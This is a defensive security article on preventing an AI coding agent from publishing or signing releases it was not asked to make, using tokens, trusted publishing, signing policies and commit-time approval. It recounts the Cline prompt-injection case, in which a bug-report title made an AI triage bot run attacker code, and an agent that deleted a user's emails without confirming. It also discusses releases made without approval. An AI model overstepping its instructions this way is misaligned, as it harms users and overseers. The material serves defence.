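Some companies install packages from a mirror, their own copy of a registry. A mirror may keep a bad version after the registry has removed it.

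The hypothetical company can easily reduce the damage by having its agent mark the work as a pre-release, numbered `3.0.0-rc.1`. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for them, and npm's publish command fails for a pre-release without an explicit tag. A maintainer sets the final number when the release is ready.

Until recently, a PyPI token could also add files to old releases. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that an attacker with a stolen token could have poisoned a version that people had trusted for years. PyPI knew of no such attack. Before changing the rule, it checked the 15,000 most popular projects and found only 56 that had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

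### Account-wide and package-limited tokens

PyPI offers tokens for a whole account or for one project. An npm token can cover all of a user's packages or up to 50 selected packages or package groups, and the user can restrict it to certain network addresses. Since October 2025, new npm tokens with write access last seven days by default and 90 at most, as GitHub announced in *Strengthening npm security* (2025).

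| Credential | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI account token | Every project the account can publish | Until someone revokes it |
| PyPI project token | One project | Until someone revokes it |
| npm write token | All the user's packages, or up to 50 selected packages or groups | 7 days by default, 90 at most |
| PyPI trusted publishing | Every project that trusts the workflow | 15 minutes |
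| npm trusted publishing | The package that trusts the workflow | Minutes |

Limiting a token to one package helps if an agent tries to publish the wrong package, but it doesn't help the manager in the example, whose agent publishes the right package when she wanted no release.

A second factor, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a security key, could stop an unwanted release. PyPI requires one when a person logs in to its website, but a program with a token can upload without one. npm requires one when someone publishes with an ordinary token, unless the token's creator selected "Bypass 2FA". Companies use that option for automated builds, where nobody is present to enter a code.

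GitHub is gradually restricting these bypass tokens. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced that they can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change trusted publishing settings. Previously, a leaked token could create its own replacements. Starting in January 2027, GitHub plans to stop the tokens from publishing directly, but they will be able to read private packages and submit a version for a maintainer to approve.

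### How trusted publishing works

PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes the exchange. For the invented library, it would go like this:

1. A maintainer registers a trusted publisher on PyPI. The entry names GitHub, the repository `example/library`, the workflow file `publish.yml` and the environment `release`. A GitHub environment is a named set of conditions, such as a reviewer's approval, that a job must meet before it runs.
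2. Later, someone creates the tag `v3.0.0` in the repository, and GitHub starts the workflow.
3. The publishing job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub agrees only if the job has the permission `id-token: write`.
4. GitHub signs a token that names the job's repository, workflow file and environment.
5. The job sends the token to PyPI, which verifies GitHub's signature and compares the three names with its list of trusted publishers.
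6. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that works for 15 minutes.
7. The job uploads the package.

npm's version works in much the same way. In both registries the environment is optional, so a maintainer who leaves it out gets a match on repository and filename alone.

The npm documentation says nobody can extract or reuse these short-lived tokens, but PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that jobs can leak them and that anyone who intercepts an identity token can exchange it for upload tokens until it expires. The warning is justified, at least for PyPI, because its upload token works like any other bearer token during its 15-minute lifetime.

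Neither registry checks the branch or the contents of the workflow file. In June 2026, someone with access to a Red Hat maintainer's account used this gap to publish more than 30 harmful npm packages, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026). Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attacker created temporary branches, some lasting about a second, and added a new workflow file with the expected name to each. BoostSecurity infers from the successful releases that npm's settings did not require an environment.

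PyPI advises maintainers to treat a trusted publisher like an API token and let someone start the workflow only if they would give that person the token. By default, anyone who can commit to a repository can also edit its publishing workflow and change which event starts it. If the invented company had switched to trusted publishing and deleted its npm and PyPI tokens but changed nothing else, the agent could still have published version 3.0.0 with its original GitHub token.

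### A release workflow the agent cannot start

In the layout below, the agent keeps the narrow GitHub token from the preparation job. The publishing workflow looks like this in outline:

```
on:
  push:
    tags: ['v*']

permissions:
  contents: read

jobs:
  build:
    # Check out the tag, run the tests, save library.tgz
  publish:
    needs: build
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: release
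    permissions:
      id-token: write
    steps:
      # Fetch library.tgz from the build job
      - run: npm stage publish ./library.tgz
```

The build job runs tests and scripts that the agent may have written, so it has no permission to request an identity token. The publishing job only fetches the finished package and submits it, and a similar job uploads the Python package. PyPI recommends separating building from publishing because it leaves very few steps that could leak the token.

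The `release` environment accepts only tags that begin with `v`, and one of two named maintainers must approve each job. The company also configures GitHub so that the person who started a job can't approve it.

| Step | Who can do it | What stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change code on the preparation branch | Agent or developer | Nothing |
| Propose version 3.0.0 for merging | Agent or developer | Nothing |
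| Merge into the main branch | Maintainer, after a review | Branch protection |
| Change `publish.yml` | Maintainer, after a review | Its token lacks the `workflows` permission |
| Create the tag `v3.0.0` | Maintainer | Tag protection |
| Start or repeat the workflow by hand | Maintainer | Its token can only read workflow runs |
| Approve the `release` environment | One of two named maintainers | It is not on the list of reviewers |
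| Change the trusted publisher | Package owner on the registry | It has no registry login |

If the agent takes the manager's request as an order to release, GitHub refuses the merge and the tag. Running `npm publish` in the container fails because there is no credential to send. The agent can at most open a pull request called "Release 3.0.0", which a maintainer can close.

Since June 2026, GitHub has also let companies set a policy on which people and events may start workflows. The policy can cover all 40 repositories, including any where someone forgot to set individual rules.

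The layout still depends on careful review. The agent's edits to the build scripts determine what goes into `library.tgz` once a maintainer merges them, so reviewers have to read those edits as closely as changes to the library itself.

The company also has to revoke its old npm and PyPI tokens, which could otherwise still be used to publish. On npm, it should choose the setting "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens", which does not affect trusted publishing. PyPI attaches trusted publishers to projects rather than people, so removing a former maintainer leaves any publisher they registered in place.

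Whoever changes the npm settings should do it on a computer where no agent is running. npm's command for registering trusted publishers lets the user skip further second-factor checks for five minutes after passing one, an option meant for people with dozens of packages to set up. An agent under the same login could use those five minutes to register a workflow that it can start.

### Approval at the registry

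The workflow above uses `npm stage publish`, which GitHub made generally available in May 2026 (*Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*). The command uploads the package to a queue, where the public cannot install it. A maintainer can download the package, inspect it, and approve it with a second factor. According to npm, the credential a workflow gets through trusted publishing cannot approve packages.

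Since September 2026, maintainers have also had to wait for npm's malware scan to finish before they can approve a package. The scan would not help with the invented release, because unfinished software is not malware.

A package can have up to ten trusted publishers, and npm accepts a request that matches any one of them. A forgotten entry that allows direct publishing can therefore still be used to skip staging, even if a newer entry allows only staging. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends limiting every entry to staging. Entries from before May 20, 2026 allow direct publishing, so a company that adopted trusted publishing early has to change them.

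npm also offers stage-only tokens for build systems that cannot use trusted publishing. The npm documentation warns against treating them as a general security boundary. An agent with one could move the `latest` label back to a version with a known flaw, and nobody would have to approve that. Trusted publishers have a separate permission for moving labels, which is off by default.

PyPI does not support staged releases yet. *PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022) proposes them but is still a draft. Approval of the `release` environment is therefore the last check before the public can install the Python package, so the maintainer should download the file from the build job and inspect it before approving.

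Some maintainers publish packages from their own computers instead of through a build system. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, calls this the most secure choice for many projects when combined with a strong second factor. It favours this approach for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers, partly because fewer hidden parts can go wrong. The advice is harder to follow when an agent works on the same computer, since the agent could change the files just before the maintainer enters the authentication code.

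### Cline's shared cache

In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up a workflow in which Claude sorted new bug reports on GitHub and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the workflow could only read the repository and write to bug reports, but it shared a cache of reusable build files with the workflow that published a new version every night.

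An attacker could write instructions in the title of a report that made Claude run the attacker's code. That code could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act until he made it public on February 9, then removed the affected workflows within 30 minutes. It then tried to replace its tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one kept working. On February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version also installed an unrelated AI agent called OpenClaw but was otherwise identical to the previous release. The Hacker News reported that people downloaded version 2.3.0 about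 4,000 times in eight hours.

Cline has since moved to trusted publishing. If it had done so earlier and deleted its npm tokens, an attacker would have had no token to use on February 17. But even then, while the flaw was open, an attacker's code in the nightly job could have requested an identity token and used it to publish a version.

Someone reviewing the bug-sorting agent's access would have found narrow permissions and might easily have missed the cache. GitHub has since made the cache read-only for workflows that outsiders can trigger. npm's sample release workflow turns caching off, and the hypothetical company should do the same in its build job, because altered cache files could end up in the finished package.

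### Repository names that others could claim

In the second case, an attacker would not have needed a credential or an agent. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* reports that npm identified each trusted repository only by owner and repository name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. A stranger could then create a repository under that name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and publish the package.

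Bloom Security, which found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages that together had over a million downloads a month. It demonstrated the attack on one of its own packages, but nobody knows whether anyone has used it on other people's packages.

GitHub gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm did not check them. PyPI already checked the owner's number for GitHub repositories, though it warns that a similar attack remains possible through GitLab. In guidance for registries, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation writes that a registry must be able to sufficiently trust the details it checks, and that these details differ between build systems.

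GitHub announced a fix on October 2, 2026. A new trusted publisher now expires unless it publishes successfully within two days, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say whether it had tied older trusted publishers to their repositories in the same way. Maintainers can run `npm trust list` to check that each entry names a repository they still control, and should recreate any entry whose repository has been renamed or transferred.

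An agent with permission to rename repositories could have opened this gap during an ordinary clean-up. By renaming an old repository, it could have given up the right to publish a package without contacting npm.

### What keyv's build records proved

When a workflow in a public repository uses trusted publishing, npm normally attaches build provenance, a signed record of the repository, workflow, branch and commit that produced the package. Users can check this record to see whether the package came from the project they expected.

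On August 4, 2026, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a JavaScript library with roughly 127 million weekly downloads. The attacker added harmful code to the main branch and made a release. The release had a valid build record because the project's own workflow had built the package from its real repository.

The marketing chief of the security company Morphisec wrote in an SC Media commentary that the malicious code then spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours. It spread by collecting publishing tokens from the build machines that installed it. The count is uncertain because it was still rising when researchers published their first reports. Trusted publishing would have left fewer tokens for the code to collect, but it would not have prevented the first release, which went through keyv's own workflow. Staged publishing might have prevented that release if the attacker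 controlled the GitHub account but not a maintainer's npm login.

A build record is most useful when it differs from those of earlier releases. In the Red Hat case, the records named the temporary branches, so a user who checked the branch as well as the repository could have noticed the difference. It is also a warning sign if a release is the project's first from a new repository, or if it has no record when earlier releases did. The keyv record named the usual repository, so users had no such clue.

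Version 3.0.0, the invented company's mistaken release, would also carry a valid record naming the right repository and workflow if the agent could merge its own work and create the version tag, and no one had to approve the job. Trusted publishing removes the stored token, but it gives the right to publish to whoever can start the workflow, which can include an agent.

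## Limiting the use of signing keys and certificates

The invented company distributes its desktop application from its own update server, so package registry rules don't apply to it. Customers' computers accept the application because it carries the company's signature. The company therefore has to limit which files its signing key can sign, as well as who can publish its packages.

### What a signature makes other computers do

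A code signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. The certificate adds the publisher's name. Computers act on this information without asking a person to judge the software. Windows shows the publisher's name instead of warning that the publisher is unknown, and macOS by default blocks downloaded applications that lack a valid signature or Apple's notarization. Many updaters automatically install a new version if the same publisher signed both it and the old one. A server can also give a program access because the program holds the private key for a certificate the server trusts.

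The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and software makers, sets rules for publicly trusted code-signing certificates. According to its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), such a certificate identifies only the publisher, not a particular piece of software. If someone signs an unfinished version with the publisher's key, customers' computers treat it like any tested release.

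### A copied key and a misused key

A thief who copies a signing key can sign files on another machine until the certificate expires or someone revokes it. A person or program can also have the key sign the wrong file without copying it. A hardware security module is a device that creates a key internally and signs on request without releasing it. This prevents the key from being copied, but not from being used to sign the wrong file.

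Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum has required the private keys for publicly trusted code-signing certificates to be kept in certified hardware. A company can run its own hardware module, use a cloud key service that keeps the key in such hardware, or hire a signing service. These rules don't cover the certificates Apple issues for Mac software, and developers can keep those keys in ordinary files.

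Adobe kept its keys in hardware modules in 2012, and attackers still got valid signatures. The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012) reports that Adobe discovered this when it received two malicious programs signed with its certificate. Adobe believed the attackers had entered through another machine, reached a build server and requested signatures the way that server did for real Adobe software. An Adobe spokeswoman confirmed in iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware* that nobody had extracted the key.

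Like that build server, the agent in the mistaken release could use the key to sign any file it chose, so moving the key into hardware would not have prevented the mistake.

### How a signing service decides

A separate signing service can check each request before using the key to sign anything. The build can send the service a hash instead of the whole file. A hash is a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. *Simplifying Code Signing for Windows Apps* (annilayan, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes this arrangement in Artifact Signing, Microsoft's signing service. A tool on the build machine computes the hash, and the service returns a signature.

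This is fast and keeps the file private, but the service can't tell from a hash whether the file is a release, a test build or malware. It has to learn where the file came from, and it can't simply believe the program that asks. For the invented application, a request could go like this:

1. The release workflow builds the application from the tag `v3.0.0`. The build system records the hash of the result together with the repository, tag and workflow.
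2. A separate signing job, which installs no packages and runs no project scripts, sends the hash to the signing service. It also sends its workload identity and the release number.
3. The service verifies the identity and checks that this job may use the production certificate.
4. It looks up the hash in the build system's own records. The repository, tag and workflow must match the ones in its policy.
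5. It checks that the maintainers have opened release 3.0.0 for signing.
6. The hardware signs the hash, and the service adds a trusted timestamp.
7. The service logs the hash, the job, the release and the time, then returns the signature for the job to attach to the file.

Simpler designs leave out step 4. The PyOxidizer project, which makes a tool for packaging Python programs, built a way for a build machine to request signatures from a key on someone else's computer. *Remote Code Signing Design and Security Considerations* explains that if attackers can't get the key, their next best attack is to trick the signer into signing malicious content. The project's design addresses outsiders who intercept or forge requests, but it assumes that the build machine accurately reports what it is submitting for signing. A company can't assume this of a machine where an agent can edit the build scripts.

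PyOxidizer also requires the signer to be online and take part in each session, so nobody can request signatures while the signer is away. After its breach, Adobe went further and had people verify offline that each file was genuine Adobe software.

Like keyv's build record, a match in step 4 shows where the file came from but not whether its code is safe. The service will still sign a build that contains an agent's faulty change, if a maintainer has merged it, or a build that installed a compromised package.

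### Test signatures for the agent

The manager wanted a build that her colleagues could look at on Monday, and testing an installer or updater often requires a signed file. The agent therefore needs some way to get signatures while it prepares the desktop application. The company can give it a second certificate that only the company's test machines trust. In outline, the signing service's policy looks like this:

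```
default: refuse

rules:
  - caller: prepare-release-agent
    repository: example/desktop-app
    certificate: test
    limit: 20 signatures an hour

  - caller: release-signing-job
    repository: example/desktop-app
    tag: v*
    certificate: production
    require: [build-record, open-release]
    limit: 4 signatures a release
```

If the agent takes the manager's request as an order to release, it can sign version 3.0.0 only with the test certificate. The file runs on the test machines, but customers' computers don't recognise the signature and the application's updater rejects it. The agent's request for a production signature fails because only the release signing job can get one.

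The two certificates must have different keys. If both used the production key, anyone could attach the production certificate to a "test" signature and the result would be valid. The company also has to keep the test certificate off customers' machines and out of the updater's list of accepted publishers. Developers sometimes add a test certificate to that list to get a build working and then forget to remove it before release.

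Microsoft's signing service offers "Public Trust Test" certificates. They imitate real signatures, but Windows does not trust them by default. A company using the service can assign signing rights to an agent through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and should check that those rights cover only the test profile.

### Cloud keys, rate limits and split keys

A cloud key service can provide the hardware for such a system. The blog post *A signing key that never leaves KMS* describes a release key in AWS KMS, Amazon's key service. The release job gets a short-lived role that allows two operations on one key:

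```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["kms:Sign", "kms:GetPublicKey"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:kms:eu-west-1:111122223333:key/release"
}
```

The job can request signatures and read the public key, but it can't delete the signing key or change who may use it. An intruder who takes over the job can request signatures only while that access lasts, but could have kept signing for years with a copied key.

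Replacing a key held in KMS takes more work than replacing one stored in a file. KMS does not automatically rotate keys of this type, so the developer has to create a new key pair, publish its public key alongside the old one, and sign with both pairs until users have switched to the new one.

A sign-only permission limits what the job can do with the key, but not what it can sign. KMS signs whatever hash it receives and has no record of the company's releases. The invented company should therefore give this permission to its signing service, which makes the checks, rather than to the build job or the agent. The agent also shouldn't have the cloud administrator key, since it could probably use that key to grant itself permission to sign.

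Rate limits are easy to add. If each release has an application and an installer for both Windows and macOS, it needs four signatures, so a fifth request should fail and alert someone. This would stop a compromised job from signing hundreds of files. It does little against a single malicious file, and two malicious programs were enough to make Adobe revoke its certificate. The limit is more useful as an alarm, if someone reads the alerts.

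Threshold signing removes the single key altogether. Several parties hold shares of it, and a set number of them must contribute before a valid signature exists. RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how this works with two parties. An ordinary RSA signature on a padded hash h is

s = hᵈ mod N

where d is the private key and N is a public number. If the company splits d into two random-looking parts with d = d₁ + d₂, each party raises h to the power of its own part. Multiplying the results gives the ordinary signature:

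h^d₁ × h^d₂ = h^(d₁ + d₂) = hᵈ (mod N)

A signing key can be split between two parties so that neither sees the other's share and neither can sign alone. Users verify the signature with the same public key as before. More elaborate schemes let any two of three parties sign, so the company can still release software if one share is lost.

The benefit depends on the parties making different checks. If the signing service and a second server both approve whatever the build job sends, the agent only has to mislead the build job. The second party adds more protection if it rebuilds the application from the tagged source on its own machine and contributes only when it gets the same hash. This requires a build that produces identical files every time, which many projects don't have.

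Splitting a key is also hard to combine with a publicly trusted certificate, because the issuer has to confirm that certified hardware creates, stores and uses the key. The company has more freedom with signatures that only its own updater checks. Instead of splitting a key for these, it could make the updater require two ordinary signatures from two separate services.

### Certificates that last months, days or minutes

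The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime of code signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days, starting with those issued on March 1, 2026. Seven issuers and Microsoft voted for the change, and two issuers abstained. DigiCert, one of the issuers in favour, limits its certificates to 459 days to stay safely within the maximum.

| Certificate | Longest lifetime | Where the private key is |
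|---|---|---|
| Public code signing, issued before March 2026 | 39 months | Certified hardware, if issued since June 2023 |
| Public code signing, issued since March 2026 | 460 days | Certified hardware, including cloud services |
| Microsoft Artifact Signing | 72 hours, with a new certificate daily | Microsoft's hardware, with no export |
| Sigstore | 10 minutes | The signer's machine, as a one-time key |

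Sigstore is a free signing system that developers use mainly for open-source packages. According to Sigstore, the signer gets an identity token from a login provider, creates a new key pair, and sends the public key and token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate issuer. Fulcio returns a certificate that expires after ten minutes. The signer signs the file and records the signature in a transparency log.

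There is no long-term key to steal, but anyone who can get the identity token can get a certificate, much as with trusted publishing. Security therefore depends on which identities users accept. If the company's updater accepts only signatures from the release workflow, it won't install files that the agent signs under its own identity.

As with short-lived tokens, a short certificate lifetime does little to prevent mistakes. Microsoft's service renews the certificate automatically, so an agent with access could get the wrong file signed on any day. Since nobody can export the key, changing the certificate daily mainly helps when the company has to withdraw a signature. Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management*, which uses the service's earlier name, explains that the company can revoke one day's certificate without invalidating anything signed on other days. By contrast, a company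 that signs one release a week with a 460-day certificate would use the same certificate for about 65 releases.

### How timestamps affect revocation

A trusted timestamp keeps a software signature valid after its 72-hour certificate expires, because computers check whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Without the timestamp, the signature would expire with the certificate, which would make such a short-lived certificate impractical for software.

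Under the forum's rules, a signature with a timestamp t, made with a certificate that is valid from a to b, stays valid after the certificate expires as long as

a ≤ t ≤ b

If the issuer revokes the certificate as of a certain date, the signature must also have been made before that date. The issuer may set the date in the past. Adobe used such a date in 2012, when it revoked its certificate only for code signed after July 10 of that year. If a file has no timestamp, a computer can't reliably tell whether it was signed before the revocation date.

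Suppose the company signed version 2.8 on March 2, its agent got a production signature for the unfinished version 3.0.0 on March 10, and the company signed a security fix, 2.8.1, on March 11. All three files have timestamps.

| What the issuer revokes | 2.8 | 3.0.0 | 2.8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived certificate, as of March 12 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Long-lived certificate, as of March 10 | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
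| Long-lived certificate, from its first day | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Only Microsoft's certificate for March 10 | Valid | Invalid | Valid |

The mistake in the first row is easy to make because March 12 may be the day the company reports the problem. The choice in the second row withdraws both the bad release and the security fix, so the company then has to sign the fix again with a new certificate.

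Issuers must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of a written request from its owner. Computers may keep accepting the certificate after it is revoked, because an issuer's list of revoked certificates can remain current for up to ten days. On Microsoft's service, the owner can revoke a day's certificate in the Azure portal. Microsoft warns that deleting the certificate profile doesn't revoke any certificates and that existing signatures stay valid.

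Under CA/Browser Forum rules, an issuer that knows attackers have twice taken over a company's signing keys may not issue that company another certificate unless a platform's maker expressly allows it.

Apple is stricter about revocation. Once it revokes a Developer ID certificate, the kind used for Mac software distributed outside its store, users can't install applications signed with it, and installed copies no longer open. Apple states no exception for files with earlier timestamps. Developers can't revoke these certificates themselves and have to ask Apple to do it.

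### OpenAI's certificate replacements in spring 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to accept these drawbacks even though its certificate had probably not been stolen. On March 31, attackers had published harmful versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and added a package that installed a backdoor. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

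One of OpenAI's GitHub workflows for signing Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) states that this workflow had access to the certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser. OpenAI judged that the attackers had probably not copied the certificate, because of when the malicious code ran and when the certificate entered the job, but still treated it as compromised.

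OpenAI signed new versions of all four products with a new certificate and worked with Apple to stop notarization under the old one. It also reviewed everything notarized with the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. It scheduled the old certificate's revocation for May 8, four weeks after its April 10 announcement. From then on, macOS would block new downloads and launches of applications signed with that certificate, and older versions would get no more updates.

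The notarization block made the delay reasonable. A thief with the certificate could still have signed a fake ChatGPT app, but macOS would have refused to open it unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also said it would revoke the certificate earlier if it found signs of misuse.

The four weeks before revocation gave users time to update. Suppose a company has 100,000 Mac users, all on an old version, and half of those still on it update each week. If Apple revoked the certificate at once, the application could stop opening for all 100,000. After four weeks, only 6,250 would still have the old version. OpenAI has not published the real figures.

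Some users evidently missed the change. One found Codex in the trash and suspected a dispute between the two companies, according to a thread on Apple's developer forum titled *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's statement. OpenAI told businesses that allow only approved applications to update any rule that checks the certificate's fingerprint, though rules based on its Apple team number could stay the same.

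OpenAI traced the incident to two settings in the workflow. The workflow referred to an outside component by a movable tag, like the ones attackers changed in the Trivy case, instead of by a fixed commit. It also set no minimum age for new packages; a minimum would have made it skip a version published that day. Correcting these settings makes another bad package less likely to get in. A separate signing job would have helped even with the bad package installed, because the package would have run in a build job that had no certificate to copy.

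OpenAI might not have needed to replace the certificate if it had used a signing service. The harmful package could still have requested signatures while the job ran, but the service would have logged each one. If every entry had matched a known release, OpenAI could have kept the certificate. Logs can't rule out misuse when a thief may have copied the key, because they don't record what the thief signs elsewhere.

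OpenAI had to do it again after another harmful package reached two employees' computers, as it reported on May 13 in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The employees had access to code repositories that contained signing certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows. The attackers copied a limited amount of credential material from the repositories, though OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused it. OpenAI had started to introduce stricter package settings after the Axios incident, but these two computers did not have them yet.

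Mac users had to update again by June 12. Many had installed a version with a new certificate only weeks before. Windows and iOS users did not have to do anything.

For the invented company, revoking the Mac certificate would probably be the wrong response to the mistaken release. Version 3.0.0 is unfinished rather than malicious, and revocation would also disable every good copy signed with that certificate. The notarization block that protected OpenAI's users would not help either, because the agent had already gotten version 3.0.0 notarized. The company would do better to take the file off its update server and quickly release a corrected version.

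### Commit signatures and client certificates

Developers can also sign commits. This has smaller consequences than signing an application, since GitHub mostly just shows a "Verified" badge, but some repositories reject unsigned commits.

The developer blog Haacked describes a way to sign commits made by a Claude Code agent that works for hours on an unattended Mac. Apple's security hardware holds the signing keys and cannot export them. When the agent commits, the signing request goes over a remote connection to whichever device the developer has at hand, and he approves it with a face scan or a double-click on his watch.

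The hardware requires approval only if the developer chose that setting when creating the key. Otherwise, it silently signs for any program that runs under the developer's account. The signing tool can also keep an approval active for a while, and it signs silently during that time too. Forwarding requests is also risky, because anyone with administrator rights on the remote machine can send them.

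When an agent signs commits with a developer's key, the commits carry the developer's signature although the agent wrote the code. A borrowed login creates the same problem. Giving the agent its own signing key, registered to its own account, solves this and still satisfies a rule that requires signed commits.

A client certificate lets a program connect to a server, as in mutual TLS, and the server uses the name on the certificate to decide what the program may do. The company should limit the rights the server grants to that name and issue a new certificate for each job. It should also block the agent's access to its internal certificate issuer, because an agent that could request certificates under any name could connect as the release workflow or a database administrator.

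A client certificate is much easier to withdraw than a code-signing certificate. The company runs the server that checks client certificates, so it can refuse one on the next connection, and customers don't have to install anything.

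## Requiring approval at the moment an action takes effect

Narrow credentials keep the agent from releasing version 3.0 on its own, but the company will eventually want to release it. Someone then has to decide whether to approve the release, and that approval protects customers only if it covers exactly what the company releases.

### Which actions need a person

A person should decide when the company could not reverse an action by itself, or when the action reaches people outside the company. The inventory already records both for each credential. For the 3.0 release, this gives:

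| Step | Can the company undo it alone? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Change code on the preparation branch | Yes | Nobody has to |
| Merge into the main branch | Yes | A reviewer, as with any change |
| Publish to npm and PyPI | No | A maintainer |
| Sign the application for production | No | A maintainer |
| Offer the application on the update server | Only for customers who have not installed it | A maintainer |
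| Run the conversion script on customer data | Only with a recent backup | A maintainer |

Microsoft takes a similar position. It told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The last four rows can go into one release request, so a maintainer makes one decision instead of answering several prompts. The request should still list each action separately. If someone adds the conversion script after the maintainer has agreed to publish, the script needs its own approval.

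### Why a question in the chat window is not enough

Suppose the agent writes to the manager, "Everything for 3.0 is ready. Shall I finish up?" She answers "Yes, go ahead", thinking of the build for her colleagues. The agent wrote the question and interprets the answer, and its credentials would have worked even if it had never asked. Her answer also doesn't name a file or a registry.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her, and did not stop when she told it to.

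A permission prompt from the host program is better, because ordinary software shows the command and waits for an answer. But the user can turn these prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The prompt also covers only commands that go through the host program, so a build job the agent has edited can run the same command without a prompt.

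The approval therefore belongs at the last point where a system can refuse an action before it has a lasting effect. For the desktop application this is the update server, and for the conversion script it is the production database. Every request has to pass through that service, whichever program sends it.

The maintainer should approve the action on the service's own page, using a security key and a device that runs no agents. The agent can submit a request and read the decision, but it has no login that would let it make the decision. The service also has to check its own records for the approval, because relying on the agent's report that a maintainer had agreed would be no safer than taking approval in the chat window.

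### What the approver should see

A command alone is a poor basis for an approval decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run.

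For the desktop application, the request could look like this:

| Item | What the maintainer sees |
|---|---|
| File | `desktop-3.0.0.dmg`, with its full hash |
| Version | 3.0.0, replacing 2.8.1 |
| Destination | Production update server, all customers |
| Difference from 2.8.1 | Link to the changed code; new script that deletes one database table |
| Tests | 412 passed, 9 failed |
| Origin | Release agent, after the manager wrote "get the 3.0 release ready" |
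| Cannot be undone | Installed copies; the production signature; any table without a backup |

The hash is needed to identify the exact file, because a changed build could have the same name and version. The difference from the last release shows the maintainer what is new. The manager's original words are included because the maintainer may notice from them that the manager asked only for preparation.

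Ordinary software should fill in these items from the file, the repository and the test records. If the agent writes the summary, the summary will include anything the agent has misunderstood, and an outsider could influence the text. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to mislead human reviewers.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends showing users more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be undone. It also suggests letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. On the release page, a maintainer could choose between "not this build" and "no release until the manager asks for one". After the first answer, the agent might fix the nine failing tests and ask again.

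### When an approval does not cover what happens

Even after a maintainer carefully reviews a release, the job can publish something they didn't approve. Someone may change the file after the approval, or the maintainer may withdraw the approval while the job is waiting. The approval may also be for the test server while the job uploads to production.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories of this kind from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have since fixed the flaws. In 12, nothing changed between approval and execution, but the product did something the approval had not covered. In the other five, a script, setting or policy changed and the product kept using the old approval.

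| Product | What the user approved | What the product ran |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A script | The same script after someone had rewritten it |
| OpenClaw | A file transfer on one machine | The transfer on another machine |
| Cursor | A command shown in a dialog | The command with arguments the dialog had hidden |
| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed commit | The latest version of a branch with the same name |

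The collection can't show how common such flaws are, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw. But two widely used frameworks also allow them. LangChain matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. When the tool runs, neither framework rechecks whether the approval still applies.

### Commit-time authorization

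Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. The service that makes a change lasting must find one complete and current justification for that exact change, at the moment it makes it. The justification has five parts:

| Condition | In the 3.0 release |
|---|---|
| The approval is live | A maintainer approved this release and nobody has withdrawn the approval |
| The facts behind it are current | The list of known bugs is the one the maintainer read |
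| Earlier steps are complete | The tests and the signing have finished |
| The request matches | File hash, version, destination and operation are the ones approved |
| The route is still allowed | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this release job |

All five have to belong to the same approval. Santos-Grueiro shows why with an example of two approvals for changing a support ticket. The same mistake could happen in the release.

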